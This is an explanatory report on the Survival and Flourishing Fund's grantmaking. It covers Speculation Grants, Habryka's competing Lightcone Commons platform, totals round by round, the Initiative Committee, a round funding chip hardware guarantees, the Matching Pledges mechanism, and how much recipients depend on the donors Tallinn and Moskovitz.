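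There is a reasonable case for more caution with Speculation Grants than with the round. A single Speculator can approve one, without discussion among several Recommenders or a final review by the Funder. If a group with a fast grant later turned out to be encouraging violence, the damage could spread to Tallinn and every other grantee. SFF had also warned from the start that Speculators' suggestions do not bind it. None of this helps a group that had already made plans around the money. And if Habryka has described the rule accurately, a lifetime ban over a line of fiction goes well beyond what such caution requires.

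Habryka is not neutral, because he is a Speculator, his organisation receives SFF grants, and he was about to launch a competing platform when he made these criticisms. He says the block on advocacy groups finally pushed him to launch it.

### Lightcone Commons

The platform opened for applications in the summer of 2026. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) estimated that the first round would distribute $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations around 22 October and a new round every three months after that. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the funders. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund each planned to contribute about $2 million.

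It uses a version of the S-Process but drops the features that Habryka dislikes most. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to get in, and they only have to describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and the logistics. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. They receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform normally takes another 3%, so a $20 million round would cost funders up to $1 million on top of the grants.

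Funders and evaluators can't block one another's grants. Funders can have Habryka's nonprofit or company send the money for them, but he reserves the right to refuse particular payments. A funder can get around a refusal by paying the grantee directly, so his veto is weaker than the one he attributes to SFF.

The platform calls its version of a Speculation Grant a direct grant. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages funders to add more for grants that later look excellent and to refund part of those that narrowly miss the cut. Funders decide these adjustments themselves, without a formula like the one in Alice's example. Partial refunds should make grantors a little less afraid of backing a project that the next panel might not like, but their grants are still judged by the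 panel's opinion.

One commenter on *Lightcone Commons* worried that applicants might wait two to five months for a decision, longer than at other large grantmakers. Habryka answered that the average would be closer to two months after the first round and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. Direct grants were meant to cover urgent cases, but he expected few of them in the first round. Another commenter asked whether the staff, who rate every application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it, would end up directing the money. A low rating doesn't exclude an applicant, whereas lacking a Speculation Grant usually does at SFF, but busy evaluators may well start with the highest-rated applications.

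Other grantmakers have begun to connect to Lightcone Commons. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call for proposals that closed on 31 October 2026, let applicants opt in to having their proposals shared with the platform. Habryka also expected to let SFF's Speculators use their budgets there in some form. They could do so in his earlier venture, as he explained to applicants in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. Mowshowitz, who signed up as a paid evaluator for Lightcone Commons, sees the platform as a complement to SFF.

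## Where the money has gone

SFF's rounds have grown from about $2 million in late 2019 to more than $60 million in 2026. The table compares each total with SFF's advance estimate. The figures up to 2025 come from *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and SFF's 2025 results.

| Round | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SFF-2019-Q4 | $1–2 million | $2.01 million |
| SFF-2020-H1 | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million |
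| SFF-2020-H2 | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million |
| SFF-2021-H1 | $9–10 million | $9.76 million |
| SFF-2021-H2 | $8–12 million | $9.61 million |
| SFF-2022-H1 | $5–10 million | $8.06 million |
| SFF-2022-H2 | $8 million | $10 million |
| SFF-2023-H1 | $10 million | $21 million |
| SFF-2023-H2 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million |
| SFF-2024 | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| SFF-2024, chip round | $1–4 million | $4.1 million |
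| SFF-2025 | $10–20 million | $34.92 million |
| SFF-2026, Main Round | $14–28 million | $63.64 million |

None of the thirteen rounds fell short of its estimate, and ten exceeded it, though three of those did so only slightly. Applicants can reasonably treat the estimates as conservative.

SFF also publishes yearly totals, which Longterm Wiki preserves in a copy of the fund's home page from February 2026. The totals are $2 million for 2019, $5 million for 2020, $20 million for 2021, $16 million for 2022, $33 million for 2023, $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025, which add up to the $152 million that SFF claims. Some don't match the rounds. The 2019 figure seems to leave out the opening round of $880,000. The two rounds of 2022 come to about $18 million, $2 million more than SFF's total for that year, and the grants list doesn't explain the difference.

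The 2023 rounds total $42.3 million, but SFF counts only $33 million because it leaves out the $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate round run by Lightcone. Tallinn was the largest Funder of both, and they had similar applicants, so Lightspeed settled its amounts first and SFF took them into account to avoid funding the same work twice. Tallinn asked SFF to include the Lightspeed grants in its announcement. Many Lightspeed grants were much smaller than a typical SFF grant. One, for example, was $2,400 for a survey about communicating AI risk.

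In 2024, by contrast, SFF's total of $41 million exceeded the roughly $24 million from that year's two rounds. The rest came from the Initiative Committee.

### Grants that nobody applied for

The Initiative Committee consists of Tallinn, Critch, Rogstad and between two and five anonymous voters. It approaches groups itself and offers them money, either for general use or for a project the committee has thought of. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page states that people can email the committee, but that it won't normally reply and may not read their messages.

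The fund made 28 grants in 2024, totalling $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Lightcone received $1.92 million in two grants, and the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal, received $1 million. HitRecord, the media company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, received $1.2 million for an AI safety project.

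About 41% of SFF's money that year therefore bypassed the S-Process. The committee can reach recipients who would never fill in SFF's forms, and an institute like Mila may well be one. But it has no changing panel of Recommenders, and outsiders can't see who voted. SFF has listed no committee grants since, and its 2025 total almost exactly matches that year's round, so the committee probably made few or no grants in 2025.

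### The chip round

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would pair an AI chip with a second, secure processor in a tamper-resistant casing. The second processor would check the chip's work against rules that the chip's owner can't switch off, such as a limit on the size of a training run. "Flexible" means the rules could change later, for instance after a new treaty. In principle, rival countries could then verify that they were both keeping to an agreement without trusting each other.

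The technology was immature in 2024, and SFF ran a separate round of nine grants to develop it. Tallinn gave $2.7 million to companies, with the largest grant going to Amodo Design, an engineering firm. The Future of Life Institute gave $1 million to universities and nonprofits, and Blake Borgeson added smaller amounts to all nine grants. The Initiative Committee spent another $900,000 on prototypes that year. One of the companies, TamperSec, received a further $598,000 in the 2026 Main Round, combined from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

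### What the 2025 round paid for

AI took about 86% of the 2025 money and biosecurity about 7%, by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The rest went to causes as varied as fertility, longevity and mathematics research. These were some of the largest recommendations:

| Kind of work | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Forecasting and public communication | AI Futures Project, $2,035,000; Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, $783,000; Metaculus, $750,000 |
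| Policy | AI Policy Institute, $1,635,000; RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $1,022,000; Foundation for American Innovation, $777,000 |
| Research and testing | MIRI, $1,607,000; Palisade Research, $1,133,000; FAR AI, $919,000; METR, $548,000 |
| Biosecurity | SecureDNA, $1,500,000; SecureBio, $754,000 |
| Community infrastructure | Lightcone Infrastructure, $1,311,000 |

The categories are rough. MIRI began as a research institute but now puts much of its effort into warning the public and governments about AI. If it were moved to the first row, groups that forecast, persuade or advise would clearly outweigh the laboratories at the top of the list. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, and the AI Policy Institute polls Americans about AI regulation.

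SecureDNA offers software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against known dangers. One group of evaluators, the Main Track, recommended $2.18 million of the combined $2.25 million for SecureDNA and SecureBio. SFF also still supports individual researchers through fiscal sponsors. For example, it recommended $258,000 through Lightcone for John Wentworth, who studies the theory of how minds represent the world.

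### The largest recipients

Lightcone has received more than any other organisation since the second half of 2021, based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants list up to the 2026 Main Round. The list includes Matching Pledges that the recipient may not have claimed.

| Organisation | Total |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $11.4 million |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | $8.0 million |
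| FAR AI | $6.3 million |
| METR, including its time as ARC Evals | $6.2 million |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $5.4 million |

More than half of METR's total comes from one funding round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) records $3,247,000 for the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. FAR AI received $3.1 million in the same round, about half of its total.

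Lightcone's place at the top is awkward because Habryka, its chief executive, is also a Speculator and helped design Speculation Grants, though there is no sign that he broke any rule. Many people in AI safety use Lightcone's forum, LessWrong, so Lightcone would be a natural candidate for almost any panel from that field, but a panel from outside it might not rank a discussion forum first.

### Has the circle widened?

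After serving as a Recommender in the second half of 2021, Mowshowitz wrote that most of the money had gone to groups branded as effective altruist. The payments support his account, as at least $4.8 million of that round's $9.6 million went to charities with "effective altruism" in their names, either for their own programmes or for projects they sponsored. Two of the Centre for Effective Altruism's funds, which pass money on to others, received $2.1 million in total.

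In the 2026 Main Round, such charities received less than $1 million out of $63.64 million, even counting one with only "EA" in its name. That figure overstates the change, because some groups that were once funded through those charities now receive money in other ways. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk were all funded through them in 2021, and in 2026 received a combined $2.3 million directly or through other payees. Many groups also had reason to drop the label after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its founder, one of the movement's largest donors, was disgraced.

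SFF is finding new recipients. About $22 million of the 2026 money, roughly a third, went to names that don't appear on the list for 2022 to 2025. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a few of these may be old grantees that have changed their names. The largest new recipients were Oath Technologies, with $2.98 million, and Atlas Computing, with $2.78 million. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, received $295,000. Lightcone still got the largest recommendation of the round.

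SFF's deliberate attempts to fund a wider range of grantees have had mixed results. In 2024 it introduced the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, the latter for work on how AI could empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag an application for either theme, both or neither, but Recommenders from any track can support it.

The three Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99 million in 2025, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from the whole round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another $10.71 million went to applications whose applicants had flagged both themes. Flagging both is easy and is little guide to what the work involves. The Freedom Recommenders' four largest choices were MIRI, the research programme PIBBSS, RAND and a research group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems. Three of the four had received SFF money before.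 Since Tallinn decides how much each Recommender directs, the large total probably reflects his trust in these three people more than any interest in the theme.

The Fairness Track did more to bring in outsiders. In 2024 it recommended $2.26 million, nearly two-thirds of it for seven groups that no other track supported. They included research groups at Brown University, the University of Rhode Island and the University of California, Berkeley. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no Speculation Grant for any of the seven, so Recommenders probably had to admit them to the round directly. The usual requirement of a Speculation Grant might otherwise have excluded the applicants the track was meant to attract.

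But the track has stayed small. In 2025 its recommendations totaled $1.8 million, below the estimate of $2 million to $4 million, and its share of the round fell from 12% to 5%.

SFF set up the three theme rounds of 2026 partly to diversify the organisations it funds. They have separate Recommenders who know about climate change, animal welfare or human self-enhancement. The third theme covers technical and philosophical work on improving human abilities, especially intelligence, so that people can keep pace with AI. SFF planned to announce the results by the end of November. It estimated that the three rounds would distribute at most $12 million, less than a fifth of the Main Round.

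### Matching Pledges

SFF introduced Matching Pledges in 2025, partly to make its grantees rely less on its Funders. About $9.7 million of that year's recommendations, or 28%, depended on the recipients raising money elsewhere.

The applicant chooses the matching rate. At 0.25x, Tallinn pays 25 cents for each dollar the applicant raises, and at 3x he pays three dollars. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25x and had to raise $2.78 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3x and had to raise $90,000 to collect $270,000. Grantees can collect part of a pledge, as long as they are due at least $10,000 in a quarter.

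A low matching rate is harder to satisfy, but it improves the applicant's chances in the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes the calculation. The software first calculates what each applicant would receive without matching and how much the Recommenders value that money. It then adds the outside donations needed to claim the pledge and recalculates the value, allowing for the chance that the applicant won't claim the full pledge. Finally, it multiplies the applicant's curves by the ratio of the second value to the first and reruns the allocation.

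Suppose that an applicant's first dollar is worth 10, that the value falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000, and that the applicant would receive $100,000 without matching. If it takes the whole sum as a pledge and is certain to claim it, the multipliers are:

| Rate | Outside donations needed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | $400,000 | 2.8 |
| 1x | $100,000 | 1.8 |
| 3x | $33,000 | 1.3 |

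Outside donations can't all be treated as a result of the pledge, because SFF counts a donation even if the donor had promised it before the pledge was announced or has never heard of the pledge. An established group that expects to raise $400,000 anyway can therefore choose 0.25x and nearly triple its curves with little risk, while a new group with no donors can't. Applicants may exclude a regular donor from the match, but they have no obvious reason to if it makes the pledge harder to claim.

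SFF also wants to defer partly to other donors on how much a group should receive, and this objection doesn't affect that aim. A donation shows that somebody else values the work, whether or not the pledge caused the donation. That is a reason to count outside support as evidence of quality rather than as extra money brought in by Tallinn's pledge.

The 29 pledges with published terms were worth $8.83 million, and recipients had to raise about $15.4 million to claim them all. Four groups that chose a 0.25x match had to raise $9.1 million of that. The last deadline passed on 30 September 2026, but the grants list still shows each pledge at its full value and doesn't record how much recipients claimed. SFF may therefore have paid out less than its totals show.

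### One donor, or two

About a quarter of Tallinn's money in the 2026 Main Round was in Matching Pledges, while Moskovitz's came without matching conditions. SFF also invites others to fund what Tallinn doesn't. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants beyond his budget that the Recommenders' judgements would support.

Moskovitz's arrival makes SFF less dependent on Tallinn, but it does less to diversify the field's funding, because Moskovitz was already the field's other main donor through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). Earlier in 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety research through one call for proposals, more than SFF's entire 2025 round, which also covered policy, biosecurity and other areas. The AI crash that Chen worries about could also reduce funding from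 both donors at once.

Even in the larger round, some groups still got most or all of their money from one donor. The AI Futures Project's $1.3 million and METR's $2.2 million came entirely from Tallinn, and Moskovitz supplied $3 million of Lightcone's $3.7 million.

### What the grants achieved

The breakdown by cause area doesn't measure what SFF's grants achieved, and nobody appears to have published a systematic evaluation of its past grants.

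The main clue to whether a grant succeeded is whether later Recommenders fund the group again, but their judgements vary widely. Recommended funding for METR fell from $3.2 million in the first half of 2023 to $204,000 in 2024, then rose to $548,000 in 2025 and $2.2 million in 2026. MIRI's rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.6 million in 2025, and the 2026 list has no grant for its own work. Some of this must reflect changes in what the groups needed, what other donors gave them and whether they applied. Still, each round has a new panel, and swings this large make it hard to read a repeat grant as proof that the earlier one succeeded.

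Evaluating the grants would be difficult but possible. Most of the money is for general support, so there is often no promised result to check, and the success of a forecast or a policy campaign may have many causes. The chip round would be easier to evaluate because its grants had a narrow technical aim, and an engineer could compare the prototypes with what the companies proposed to build.
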